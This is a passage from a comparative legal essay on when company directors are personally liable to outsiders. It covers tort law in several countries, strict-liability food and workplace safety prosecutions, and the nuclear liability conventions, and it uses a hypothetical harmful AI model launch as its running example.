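The court also needs jurisdiction over each director. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the US Supreme Court let a California actress sue two Florida journalists in her home state over an article aimed at her there. Working for a company did not protect them, but the court had to consider each defendant's own connection with California. In a California court, a director who joined the meeting by video from Texas might therefore contest jurisdiction, but one who lives in San Francisco could not.

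Registering in Delaware therefore gives directors little protection from this kind of claim, even if the company's charter has an exculpation clause.

### What an English director has to know

The claimants in *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998) were two franchisees who had invested their limited capital in a health food shop in Rugby (Giliker, *Piercing the conceptual veil of voluntary assumption of responsibility*). They had relied on financial projections that the franchise company had prepared carelessly. By the time of the appeal, the company no longer existed, so they were pursuing its managing director. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim because the director had never assumed personal responsibility for the projections.

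If that requirement applied to every tort, it would protect almost every director, since few directors personally promise anything to a stranger. The UK Supreme Court ruled this out in *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024). Kashif Ahmed and his sister Bushra were directors of a company that sold clothes with a "Santa Monica Polo Club" logo, which infringed the trade marks of a rival brand, Beverly Hills Polo Club. The company was liable, as a company can be even if it doesn't realise it is infringing a trade mark. It had since been dissolved, so the rival's owners pursued the Ahmeds, and the lower courts ordered them to hand over part of their salaries.

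The Ahmeds argued that directors who do their job honestly and carefully cannot be liable for the company's torts, because the law treats their acts as the company's. Lord Leggatt, writing for all five judges, replied that an act can be treated as the company's and still be the director's own. Directors cannot rely on limited liability as a defence, or on their duty to promote the company's success, because that duty never requires them to commit a tort.

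Leggatt explained *Williams* as a case about careless advice, where liability resembles contractual liability. The franchisees chose to deal with the company and rely on what it told them, and they could have asked the director for a personal guarantee. A hospital that never dealt with the developer made no such choice. Leggatt also mentioned a 1958 case in which a director was jointly liable for a crew member's injury because he had caused the company to send unseaworthy ships to sea.

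The judgment also removed a possible defence for board members. In 2001 the Court of Appeal had suggested that a director who merely votes at board meetings is not liable for the torts that follow. Leggatt saw no reason why directors who cause a tort through a board resolution should escape liability when a director who gave the same order alone would be liable.

The Ahmeds won anyway, because the trial judge had not found that they knew, or should have known, that customers were likely to confuse the two brands. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, a person who causes someone else to commit a wrong is liable as an accessory only if he or she knows "the essential facts" that make it wrongful. This applies even when the company itself is liable regardless of what it knew.

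Commentators disagree about whether the court went too far or not far enough. Leung, in a magazine for fraud and insolvency lawyers, asks whether it has cast "too wide a net" over directors. In *Procuring Trademark Infringements*, an email to other private lawyers on the day of the judgment, Stevens (2024) called the approach restrictive and, on first reading, wrong. Both reactions make sense, since the court removed directors' special protection but gave everyone, including directors, a defence of ignorance.

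The memo would be strong evidence of what the developer's directors knew. A director who had never seen it would be safer in England than in California, where it can be enough that the director should have known. An English claimant could instead argue that the director was personally careless, which does not require actual knowledge. The claimant would then have to show that the director, as well as the company, owed them a duty of care. New Zealand courts have faced this question in cases about defective buildings. According to *Directors' Liability in Negligence*, one approach there is to ask how much control the director had over the building work, even if he or she had no hands-on role.

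### Japan lets outsiders sue over a duty owed to the company

Japan's Companies Act starts from the duty that directors owe their company. Article 429 applies when directors perform their duties with "malice or gross negligence", in the translation by Monolith Law Office, a Japanese firm, and makes them compensate third parties for the resulting damage. (The word translated as malice, *akui*, means knowledge in Japanese law and doesn't require spite.)

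In 1969 Japan's Supreme Court interpreted an earlier version of this rule in the outsider's favour. The outsider must prove that the director knowingly or with gross negligence neglected a duty to the company, and that this caused the loss, but need not prove that the director was careless towards the outsider in particular. The outsider can therefore sue over a breach of a duty owed to the company and keep the damages. Outsiders have no such right under Delaware's oversight duty.

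Creditors of small insolvent companies have usually brought the claims under article 429, but the article also covers personal injury. In 2011 the Osaka High Court upheld an award against a restaurant chain and four of its directors after a 24-year-old employee died of heart failure. He had worked there for about four months, under a pay system in which 80 hours of overtime a month was standard. The directors had not set up a system to prevent excessive hours. His parents brought the claim, but the wording of article 429 would not have prevented a customer from bringing a similar one.

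*Directors Duties Regarding Climate Change in Japan* (2021) applies the same reasoning to climate risks. It warns that directors of a large company could be personally liable if they fail to set up proper internal controls for these risks, and that their liability extends to third parties if the failure is knowing or grossly negligent. On this view, if the board of a Japanese ice cream maker had no system for receiving safety reports, as Blue Bell's board allegedly had none, its directors might face claims from customers who became ill.

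Japanese courts may also be less willing than English ones to excuse a director's ignorance. Managing IP's *Japan* describes a ruling on directors' liability for their company's patent infringement. The director thought that the product did not infringe, but the court attributed this to a failure to understand the basics of the patent system. Managing IP warns that favourable legal opinions may not protect a director in this position. The Ahmeds, by contrast, avoided liability because nobody had established that they knew the facts.

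Gross negligence is still a demanding standard. A board that discussed the memo at length, asked for a second opinion and made a poor decision might well have been careless but not grossly negligent. An injured patient might then do better to rely on Japan's ordinary tort law, which requires only negligence, though the negligence must be towards the victim.

### Germany and France draw the line elsewhere

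In December 1989 Germany's Federal Court of Justice came close to making managers responsible to outsiders for how they organise a company. A supplier had delivered building materials but kept ownership of them until it was paid. If the buyer built them into a customer's house first, the supplier would instead receive the buyer's claim to payment from that customer. But the buyer had agreed with its customer not to transfer that claim. The supplier therefore lost both its materials and its security, and the buyer became insolvent.

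The court held that the buyer's managing director could be personally liable under the general law of tort. A manager's responsibility for organising the business could include a duty to outsiders to prevent the business from violating their property rights. The manager could be liable without having handled the materials or approved the delivery. If the same reasoning applied to injuries, a manager who failed to arrange proper safety testing might be liable to anyone the product hurt.

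Many German scholars thought this went too far, and the court later retreated. In 2012 it held that managers' duty to ensure the company obeys the law is in principle owed only to the company. Outsiders need a special ground for a claim, such as the manager's own participation in the tort. Two years later, in a case about door-to-door salespeople who misled households about gas contracts, the court held that a managing director's position and general responsibility for the business did not create a duty to outsiders to prevent unfair competition.

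The later cases concerned financial loss and unfair competition, but German tort law gives special protection to life, health and property. It is therefore unclear how much of the 1989 decision still applies when a badly tested product injures a patient.

French courts require outsiders who sue a director personally to show a fault that is "separable" from the director's functions. The statute is broader. Under the Commercial Code, the directors of a public limited company are liable to the company or to third parties for breaking company law, violating the company's articles or managing it badly. Read literally, this would let an outsider sue over ordinary mismanagement.

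In 2003 the Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, defined such a fault as one that is intentional, particularly serious and incompatible with the normal exercise of a director's functions. The manager in that case had deliberately misled a supplier about her company's ability to pay, and so obtained deliveries the supplier would otherwise have refused. In 2010 the court added that an intentional criminal offence counts as separable. The manager in that case had not bought compulsory insurance for building work.

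A French board that honestly underestimated the danger described in the memo would probably be safe from outsiders' claims, because deciding when to launch a product is a normal part of a board's job, even if it decides badly. California takes almost the opposite approach, in which the best reason to hold directors liable is that they made the decision themselves.

| | Who owes the duty? | To whom? | Who may sue? | For what remedy? |
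|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A director who authorises, directs or joins in a tort, or carelessly leaves a known hazard alone | People whom the conduct or hazard could foreseeably injure | The injured person | Damages, mostly for physical injury |
| England | A director who commits a tort, or knowingly causes the company to commit one | The person whose rights the tort violates | That person | Usually damages |
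| Japan | A director who neglects his or her duties knowingly or with gross negligence | The company | Anyone who suffers loss as a result | Damages |
| Germany | A manager who takes part in a tort, or has a special duty to prevent it | The person whose protected rights are at stake | That person | Damages |
| France | A director who commits a serious, intentional fault outside the normal job | Anyone the fault harms | The injured person | Damages |

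### Would every company tort become a board tort?

A board approves its company's strategy, appoints the chief executive and can stop almost any project, so it is in some sense behind everything the company does. If that counted as taking part, anyone with a claim against a company could also sue its directors. People with savings would be reluctant to serve, and those who did would spend their time investigating decisions they had sensibly delegated. The California judges accepted much of this reasoning. They required specific involvement or a specific hazard because a claimant can allege that the directors approved virtually anything the company does.

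Canadian courts have looked for a tighter limit by asking whether a director was so closely involved that the company's tort became "his own". Leggatt found this test circular. He also objected to its starting point, because people are generally liable for their own torts and anyone who wants an exception for directors has to justify it.

The participation rule seems right. It doesn't make directors liable for everything the company does, or for dangers they didn't know about and had no reason to know about. Without the rule, a driver who drove a lorry with faulty brakes could owe damages while the directors who had ordered the driver to use it owed nothing. The Supreme Court of California noted that employees often act under orders, while nobody compels a director to endanger other people. It also worried that a director could otherwise escape liability even when the company had no money.

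Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, moves away from personal fault for a different reason. As AI systems become more autonomous, it may be impossible to trace a particular harm to anyone's mistake. Petrin therefore proposes that companies owe a duty to use AI safely, whether or not an individual did anything wrong, and expects managers' personal fault to matter only marginally in the long run.

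This would help an outsider who is suing a solvent company and cannot identify which engineer was careless. It would not help much if the model had damaged 1,000 hospitals and the company could pay only a quarter of the bill. A launch decision is also not especially hard to trace, because there is a meeting, a vote and a record of who received which warning.

The greater problem with personal liability is that, if directors are liable only for what they knew, they have a reason not to ask for the memo. California's rule about what a director should have known only partly removes that reason. In a Delaware company, however, the oversight duty gives the board a reason to ask. Once the directors have read the memo, the injured patient can use it to show what each of them knew before voting.

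## When do public safety laws make directors answerable?

Some legislatures have made company leaders directly responsible for keeping the public safe, and made it a crime to fail to do so. An injured person who sues a director in tort has to prove that the director owed them a duty, and often what the director knew. Under these safety laws, the legislature has already imposed the duty, and a regulator or prosecutor enforces it, in some cases without having to prove that the director knew of the danger.

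### Rats in a Baltimore warehouse

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to ship adulterated or wrongly labelled food or drugs across state lines. A person can commit the basic offence, a misdemeanour, without knowing that anything is wrong with the goods.

In the early 1940s prosecutors charged the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which repacked other firms' drugs under its own label, and its president, Dotterweich, over bad drug shipments. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed that he knew about the shipments. He received $1,500 in fines and 60 days' probation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, so the offence covers everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden transaction.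 They refused to define who that was and left it to prosecutors, judges and juries.

Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Its leading case concerns John Park, the chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rodent droppings along the walls and beside bales of Jello. A rodent had chewed a hole in one of the bales.

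The FDA wrote to Park again. He consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him the Baltimore manager was already dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents.

Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. He also admitted that mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

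An appeals court overturned Park's conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict him without finding that he had done anything wrong. The US Supreme Court restored the conviction by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors must show that an officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. His job title alone is not enough. If he produces evidence that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

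The Philadelphia letter weakened Park's defence because it had given him a reason to doubt his subordinates. The court added that a chief executive might be able to keep 16 warehouses free of rats even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops.

Park would probably have won a Delaware oversight case. He had a system, he received a warning, and he relied on managers who were trying to fix the problem, much as Boeing's directors did before the door plug blew out. The same conduct was a crime under the food and drug law, though his punishment was very light.

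The doctrine applies to anyone with enough authority to prevent or correct the violation, whether or not they sit on the board. Park and Dotterweich both ran their companies. A director who only attended board meetings could more plausibly claim to have been powerless to prevent a violation.

### Is it fair to jail someone who didn't know?

Fines of $250 raised few questions about the doctrine's fairness, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers to prison under it. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella, and positive results became more frequent until autumn 2010. Before July 2010 no law required the company to respond by testing its eggs. It tested them once, in April 2009, and found no salmonella.

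The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. Inspectors traced the outbreak to Quality Egg, where they found live and dead rodents, frogs on the conveyor belts, and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Investigators later learned that employees had falsified safety records and bribed a government inspector.

The DeCosters pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Prosecutors accepted that they had found no one at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge nevertheless sentenced father and son to three months in prison and fined each $100,000. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the sentences by two votes to one.

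The fairness objection is almost as old as the doctrine. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in Dotterweich's case, wrote that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly attribute it to someone with no evil intention or awareness of wrongdoing. He thought a careless manager might properly answer to the company and its shareholders, but should not be convicted of a crime unless Congress had clearly authorised it. The dissenting judge in DeCoster added that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison, though another appeals court had upheld a three-month sentence for a company president in 1943, also in a case about eggs. *Execs' Prison Terms Spark Legal, Food Industry Debate* (Sellers, 2016) quotes another critic who found it "scary" that a manager could go to prison for an employee's actions.

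Courts have given several reasons for punishing executives without proof that they knew of the violation. The US Supreme Court thought Congress had reasonably placed the risk of bad food on people who could at least find out about the danger, since consumers were "wholly helpless". In Park, the judges added that nobody has to run a food company, and that the public may expect great vigilance from those who choose to. Another reason is that prosecutors could rarely enforce the law if they had to prove guilty knowledge. The Eighth Circuit said the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' misconduct. It also considered three months a relatively short sentence, and thought that a misdemeanour conviction did not gravely damage a person's reputation.

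The last point is hard to accept in the case of the DeCosters, a father and son whose imprisonment made the news. The others are good reasons to demand a lot of care from people in charge, but none justifies punishing someone who took all reasonable care and was unlucky. Gruender, one of the two judges who upheld the sentences, read Park's case as requiring negligence and agreed to the prison terms only because the DeCosters had been negligent.

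That reading answers most of the objection, but the US Supreme Court has not clearly adopted it, and in 2017 it declined to hear the DeCosters' case. A blameless manager may therefore depend on prosecutors' good sense, as the judges in Dotterweich's case admitted. Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied* notes that the FDA has removed from its manual a requirement that executives know of and take part in a violation before the agency seeks their prosecution.

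### Consent, connivance or neglect

To convict a director, British prosecutors must prove that the director was at fault. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people they don't employ to health or safety risks. This protects a wide range of people, including passers-by, customers and neighbours.

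The law also protects the public before anyone is hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum for exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling system. The prosecution did not have to show that the bacteria had reached anybody.

The duty in section 3 belongs to the employer, which is usually a company. Under section 37, a director, manager or similar officer is also guilty if the company committed the offence with that person's "consent or connivance", or if the offence was attributable to their neglect. A director who knows the relevant facts consents by agreeing to carry on, and connives by letting things continue. Neglect means failing to do something the director's job required.

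Neglect is the most useful of the three to prosecutors because it does not require knowledge. In *R v P Ltd* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that neglect can be established if the circumstances should have prompted a director to check that proper safety procedures were in place. But the prosecution still has to connect the offence to that particular director. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a case about a worker who died when a dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords said that the evidence needed depends on how close the director was to the work. Very little further evidence may be necessary for a director in daily contact with the site, while quite detailed evidence may be needed for one who was far away.

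The owner of a small building firm is therefore easier to convict than a director of a multinational, whose decisions could endanger many more people. Anyone convicted faces up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, and a court can ban them from serving as a director for up to 15 years.

### A duty to find out

New Zealand once had a similar offence, but it did not cover neglect. Officers were guilty if they had directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in their company's failure. A director who had never heard about a danger could hardly have acquiesced in it. After an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010, a royal commission concluded that this rule could not make boards play their part in managing safety.

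Parliament replaced the offence in 2015 with a duty that it took from Australia's model work safety law, which most Australian states and territories have adopted. Section 27 of the model law and section 44 of New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act require officers to exercise due diligence to ensure that their business meets its own safety duties. "Officer" covers every company director and anyone else with significant influence over management, such as a chief executive. In New Zealand's version, officers must take reasonable steps to:

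- keep their knowledge of work safety up to date;
- understand what the business does and what the dangers are;
- ensure that it has, and uses, suitable resources and processes for controlling those dangers;
- ensure that it collects information about incidents and hazards and responds in good time;
- ensure that it has, and follows, processes for complying with the law;
- check that these resources and processes exist and that people are using them.

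The Act protects workers and anyone else the work might harm. Prosecutors have to prove that a reasonable officer in the same position would have done more, but not that the officer intended to break the law or was reckless. A company can break the law even if its officers did everything they reasonably could. A court can also convict an officer without convicting the company.

In tort, a director who fears liability has a reason not to ask for a worrying memo. Here, failing to ask may itself be the offence. The duty also goes further than Delaware's oversight duty, which a director breaches only by acting in bad faith. (A legislature could write a similar list for AI developers.)

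### The port's chief executive

Early on August 30, 2020, Pala'amo Kalati, 31, was working the night shift at the Port of Auckland as a lasher, someone who secures containers to a ship. The port's rules barred anyone from coming within three container widths (about seven metres) of a working crane, but Kalati's foreman let him and a colleague work in a section next to one. The crane operator, who could not see them, lifted two containers. One lock still attached a third container to them, so it rose by a corner, broke loose and crushed Kalati.

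The port company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged its chief executive, Tony Gibson, with failing in his own duty. After a seven-week trial, a judge convicted him in November 2024. The judge later fined him NZ$130,000, out of a maximum of NZ$300,000, and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 towards prosecution costs. Maritime NZ's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025) describes this as the country's first such conviction of an officer of a large company.

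Gibson paid attention to safety. The port had a ten-person safety team, and he ran 30 workshops a year where staff could raise problems. After he saw people working beneath hanging containers, he started a search for a safer method, which led the port to introduce special platforms for the lashers. The board's chair rated him in the top quarter of the many chief executives she had worked with, and even the prosecution's main expert called him diligent and conscientious.

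He also did not know that lashers on the night shift often ignored the three-container rule. But in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026), the High Court of New Zealand dismissed his appeals against conviction and sentence because he had good reason to check. Another worker had died in 2018, and from then on Gibson was on notice that the port struggled to monitor what people actually did, rather than what the manuals told them to do. In March 2019 a report to the board warned that its table of incidents was probably incomplete. A manager twice proposed reorganising the lashers into crews with their own coaches, which would have improved supervision at night, but the company turned down both proposals. The court accepted that Gibson must have known about the second one, and thought he should have asked why efforts to improve night-time monitoring were making so little progress.

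Gibson argued that he had done at least as much as any comparable chief executive in New Zealand. The judge, Gault, replied that "reasonable" does not necessarily mean average, and that reasonable conduct in most matters does not excuse an unreasonable failure in one. The fairness objection is weaker here than in Park's case, because the prosecution had to identify what Gibson should have done, but it still has some force. The prosecution's expert seemed to accept that the accident might not have happened if Gibson had had another six months to make improvements. A busy executive may find it hard to know in advance which of many unfinished improvements a court will consider essential.

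In a similar prosecution in 2024, an Australian court acquitted an officer named Doble, who had relied on his compliance manager. Gault saw no conflict between the two decisions. Officers may rely on others when that is reasonable, but may not simply assume that all is well.

Prosecutors did not charge any of the port's directors, even though the board was its most senior safety committee. The case is therefore only indirect evidence of what the duty requires of a board. Gault saw no meaningful difference between taking reasonable steps in a governance role and in a management role, and a chief executive's job may well include both.

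Parliament has since limited an officer's duty to his or her governance role, through an amendment that became law in July. Most of the changes take effect on April 1, 2027, according to Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law* (2026). al.nz's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act 2026* expects little practical change for directors of large organisations. For a chief executive like Gibson, much would depend on whether a court considered monitoring the night shift to be governance. The amendment may be repealed before a court decides that question. The Labour Party has promised to repeal it, and after November's election the parties of the outgoing government were one seat short of a majority, as *New Zealand's Labour wins second recount in setback for National* (2026) reports.

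### What the victims get

None of these laws gives an injured person a right to sue the director for breaking it. In the United States, normally only the federal government can bring proceedings under the food and drug law. Section 47 of Britain's 1974 Act rules out civil claims for breach of section 3, and Australia's model law creates no right to sue. In New Zealand, a public scheme compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return they mostly cannot sue anyone for damages.

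The fines go to the state. Even if divided among the 56,000 people who fell ill, the DeCosters' $200,000 would have come to less than $4 each. Criminal courts can sometimes order an offender to compensate a victim, but English courts generally do this only in simple cases. The judge who sentenced Gibson made no such order because he thought the port's arrangements with Kalati's family had already addressed the harm.

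A prosecution can still help someone who has an ordinary tort claim. In England, a court hearing that claim must treat a director's conviction as proof that he or she committed the offence, unless the director proves otherwise. The state also pays for an investigation that few victims could afford; the exhibits at Gibson's trial ran to more than 4,340 pages.

But victims do not control the prosecution. Under the 1974 Act, a private person in England needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to prosecute, and New Zealand's work safety regulator now treats prosecution as a last resort. Prosecutors must also prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and in Japan they failed to do so against the TEPCO executives charged with negligence over Fukushima.

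These laws benefit outsiders mainly by giving directors a personal reason to prevent accidents. A fine can be a stronger reason than a much larger award of damages, because companies and insurers often pay damages on a director's behalf. New Zealand's Act voids insurance against its fines.

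## Who must pay the public after a nuclear accident?

Safety prosecutions can punish the people behind an accident, but they rarely compensate its victims. The governments that wrote nuclear liability law in the 1950s and 1960s wanted victims to be compensated without having to prove fault, and they wanted companies to build reactors. They therefore made the operator (the company or body licensed to run the reactor) responsible for the cost of an accident. In most countries they also stopped victims from suing anyone else, including the operator's directors.

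### An industry that nobody would insure

President Eisenhower launched "Atoms for Peace", a programme to promote civilian nuclear technology, in 1953, but American companies were slow to invest. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that an accident was unlikely but could cost more than a company owned, and that insurers could not predict the damage. In 1957 a government study, WASH-740, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers were willing to cover about $60 million, less than 1 percent of the estimated property damage.

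Suppliers had even more reason to stay away. The operator at least expected to earn a lot of money from the reactor, but a firm that made, say, a $2,000 profit on a valve could have lost everything it owned if the valve stuck and caused an accident.

Ordinary negligence law didn't suit victims either. Dozens of firms might have designed, built and repaired the plant, and each could blame the others. The best evidence might be inside a building too radioactive to enter. A farmer with contaminated fields could spend ten years in court and still fail to prove whose carelessness had caused the accident. Even if the farmer won, the firm responsible might be bankrupt.

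The US Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Western European governments signed a convention in Paris in 1960, and a conference in Vienna adopted a similar one in 1963 that is open to countries everywhere. The preamble to the Paris Convention says it aims to compensate victims adequately and fairly and to avoid hindering the development of nuclear energy.

### How the conventions work

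The operator's liability is strict, so a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The current text of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) requires proof only that a nuclear incident caused the damage. It covers injuries, damaged property and, as far as national law allows, some financial losses, such as a fishing business's lost income when radiation pollutes the sea.

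Causation can still be hard to prove. Suppose 1,000 people in a region would normally develop a certain cancer, and an accident raises the number to 1,100. The operator has caused 100 cases, but nobody can tell which. Each patient has about a 9 percent chance of being one of the 100, so a court that asks whether the accident probably caused the illness could reject all 1,100 claims.

Victims may claim only from the operator (or, in some countries, directly from its insurer), a rule called channelling. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and a valve maker can supply a nuclear plant without risking bankruptcy. Channelling also makes better use of scarce insurance. If insurers can put up only $500 million for any one accident, and the operator and four suppliers all need cover, each might get $100 million. With channelling, the operator can buy the full $500 million. The operator can recover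 money from a supplier afterwards only if their contract expressly allows it.

Each country in the Paris system must set the operator's liability for an accident at €700 million or more, though it may set a lower figure for less dangerous installations. The operator must hold insurance or another financial guarantee. Most countries cap the liability, but the convention does not require a cap, and Germany has none.

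Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that liability caps are justified because insurance would be too expensive without them. A company can't pay out more than it has, so if it is worth $2 billion, a $10 billion cap with compulsory insurance for the whole amount gives victims more than unlimited liability does.

This argument works only if the cap is higher than what the company could have paid without it. EDF, which runs France's reactors, made a profit of about €11 billion in 2024, but French law caps its liability for a reactor accident at €700 million, less than one month's profit. For a company this size, the cap mainly protects the shareholders (in EDF's case, the French state).

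Governments cover some of the losses that the operator does not. Most countries in the Paris system have also joined a supplementary convention, signed in Brussels. Under it, the country where the reactor stands provides up to €500 million after the operator's €700 million, and all the member countries together provide another €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. Anyone whose losses are still unpaid depends on a government choosing to pay more.

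Victims have 30 years from the accident to sue over a death or injury, because cancers can take decades to appear, and 10 years to sue over other damage. They must normally sue in the country where the accident happened, so a German farmer whose land is contaminated by a French reactor would have to sue in France. This is inconvenient for the farmer, but if courts in several countries awarded money from the same limited fund, victims whose courts ruled first might use it all up. The convention requires equal treatment of victims, so the French court could not let French farmers be paid first.

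The Vienna Convention has the same main provisions but sets smaller sums. Its original minimum for the operator's liability was $5 million, tied to the price of gold. A 1997 protocol raised the minimum to roughly $400 million for countries that accept it.

### A British duty to the neighbours

Section 7 of Britain's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* makes the operator liable by requiring the holder of a nuclear site licence to ensure that nothing involving nuclear matter on its site injures any person, damages anyone else's property or significantly harms the environment through its radioactivity. This is much stricter than the duty other British employers owe the public under the 1974 safety law, which requires only what is reasonably practicable.

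Outsiders can also enforce this duty themselves. In 1989 heavy rain made ponds overflow at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Aldermaston, and the water carried radioactive material onto a neighbouring estate. The owner, Blue Circle, lost a sale of the estate because of the contamination. In 1998 the Court of Appeal upheld an award of about £5 million under the Act, and Blue Circle did not have to show that anyone had been careless.

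The Merlin family found radioactive dust from the Sellafield nuclear plant in their house in Cumbria and sold the house for far less than it would otherwise have been worth. In 1990 a judge rejected their claim because the dust had not physically damaged the house, and strict liability did not cover a loss of value alone.

Parliament has since widened the Act, so the licensee must now also prevent events that create a grave and imminent threat of harm. A town that reasonably evacuates after such an event can claim the cost even if no radiation escapes, provided that someone outside the plant might otherwise have received more than a specified dose.

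The Act creates a duty to outsiders in section 7 and lets them sue for damages, but a director can never owe that duty, because the government may give a site licence only to a "body corporate".

### The American pool

The Price-Anderson Act determines who pays for an accident but lets victims choose whom to sue. If a faulty pump causes an accident, an injured neighbour can sue the pump's maker as well as the plant's owner. But the insurance the Act requires covers anyone who is liable to the public, so the pump's maker normally pays nothing. Lawyers call this economic channelling, as opposed to the legal channelling of the Paris and Vienna conventions.

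The 1957 Act originally left the question of fault to the law of each state, although Tran describes it as imposing strict liability. Since 1966, companies have had to give up most of their defences, including that they were not careless, if the regulator classifies an accident as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The regulator decided that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was not one.

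Insurers still paid victims there quickly. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and paid the lost wages of more than 600 people and families. Some recipients returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, out of the $140 million available. Around 2,000 people who blamed the accident for their illnesses also sued, but their claims failed because they had too little evidence that they had received a harmful dose of radiation.

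A worse accident would draw on several layers of money. Suppose one does $40 billion of damage to the public, as much as the AI model that damaged 1,000 hospitals. The NRC's figures from July 2025 give this result:

| Who pays | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the reactor site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
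| The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| The victims, unless Congress helps them | $23.7 billion | $40 billion |

Private insurers provide only the first $500 million, up from $450 million before January 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the next layer a "self-insurance system". Reactor owners pay into it only after an accident, when every owner must contribute, however safe its own plants are. They pay in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society notes, so the money would take years to arrive.

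(The pool may have grown slightly since July 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts one more operating reactor, because Palisades in Michigan has returned to operational status. One reactor would add about 1 percent. A treaty called the Convention on Supplementary Compensation could bring up to $57 million more from other countries.)

If the whole pool were divided among victims in proportion to their losses, each would receive about 41 cents for every dollar lost. In practice, once payouts passed 15 percent of the pool, a court would have to approve a plan for who gets paid first. Without a plan, the first people to sue could use up money needed for others who fall ill years later.

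The Act commits Congress to consider further relief after such an accident but doesn't fix an amount, so Congress could vote to pay the full $23.7 billion or very little of it. In the 1970s, people living near two planned plants in the Carolinas argued that capping their compensation was unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in 1978. One reason was that a disaster could bankrupt the utility that caused it, so ordinary tort law had never guaranteed them more.

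The owner's contribution for the damaged reactor would cover only about $166 million of the public's losses, or 0.4 percent of the $40 billion. Liability insurance for an average site costs around $1.5 million a year. If compensating the public were its only concern, the owner would have little financial reason to spend more on safety. But after an accident it would also lose a valuable reactor and have to clean up the site, for which the NRC makes it carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance. The risk to its own property probably gives an American operator more reason to be careful than its liability to the public does.

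### India lets suppliers off

India long made an exception to the usual treatment of suppliers. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The plant was run by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and many Indians thought the parent company had escaped lightly. When India passed a nuclear liability law in 2010, politicians were unwilling to give foreign reactor makers the protection other countries offered. Victims could claim only from the operator, but the operator could then recover what it had paid from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident.

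Foreign reactor makers and some Indian suppliers were reluctant to sell on those terms. In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. Operators can now recover money from a supplier only if a written contract provides for it, or from an individual who meant to cause nuclear damage. This is close to the rule in the Paris Convention.

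Victims still claim from the operator, so the change mainly affects who ultimately bears the cost. The operator's liability is capped at 30 billion rupees (a few hundred million dollars), even for the largest plants. A supplier that doesn't have to pay for an accident has less reason to check its parts, though an operator with enough bargaining power can insist on a contract that makes the supplier pay.

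### What is left for directors

None of these conventions or liability laws created a duty that directors owe to the public. They also removed or weakened tort claims that injured people might otherwise have had against directors.

Suppose the safety manager of a nuclear plant warns the board that a cooling pump is failing. The directors vote to keep the reactor running, the pump fails, and the resulting release of radiation injures a neighbour. At a chemical plant, the neighbour might have had a claim against each director who voted to keep it running. But under the Paris Convention, with a few exceptions, "no other person shall be liable" for nuclear damage, so the neighbour can claim only from the operator. The British Act has the same effect.

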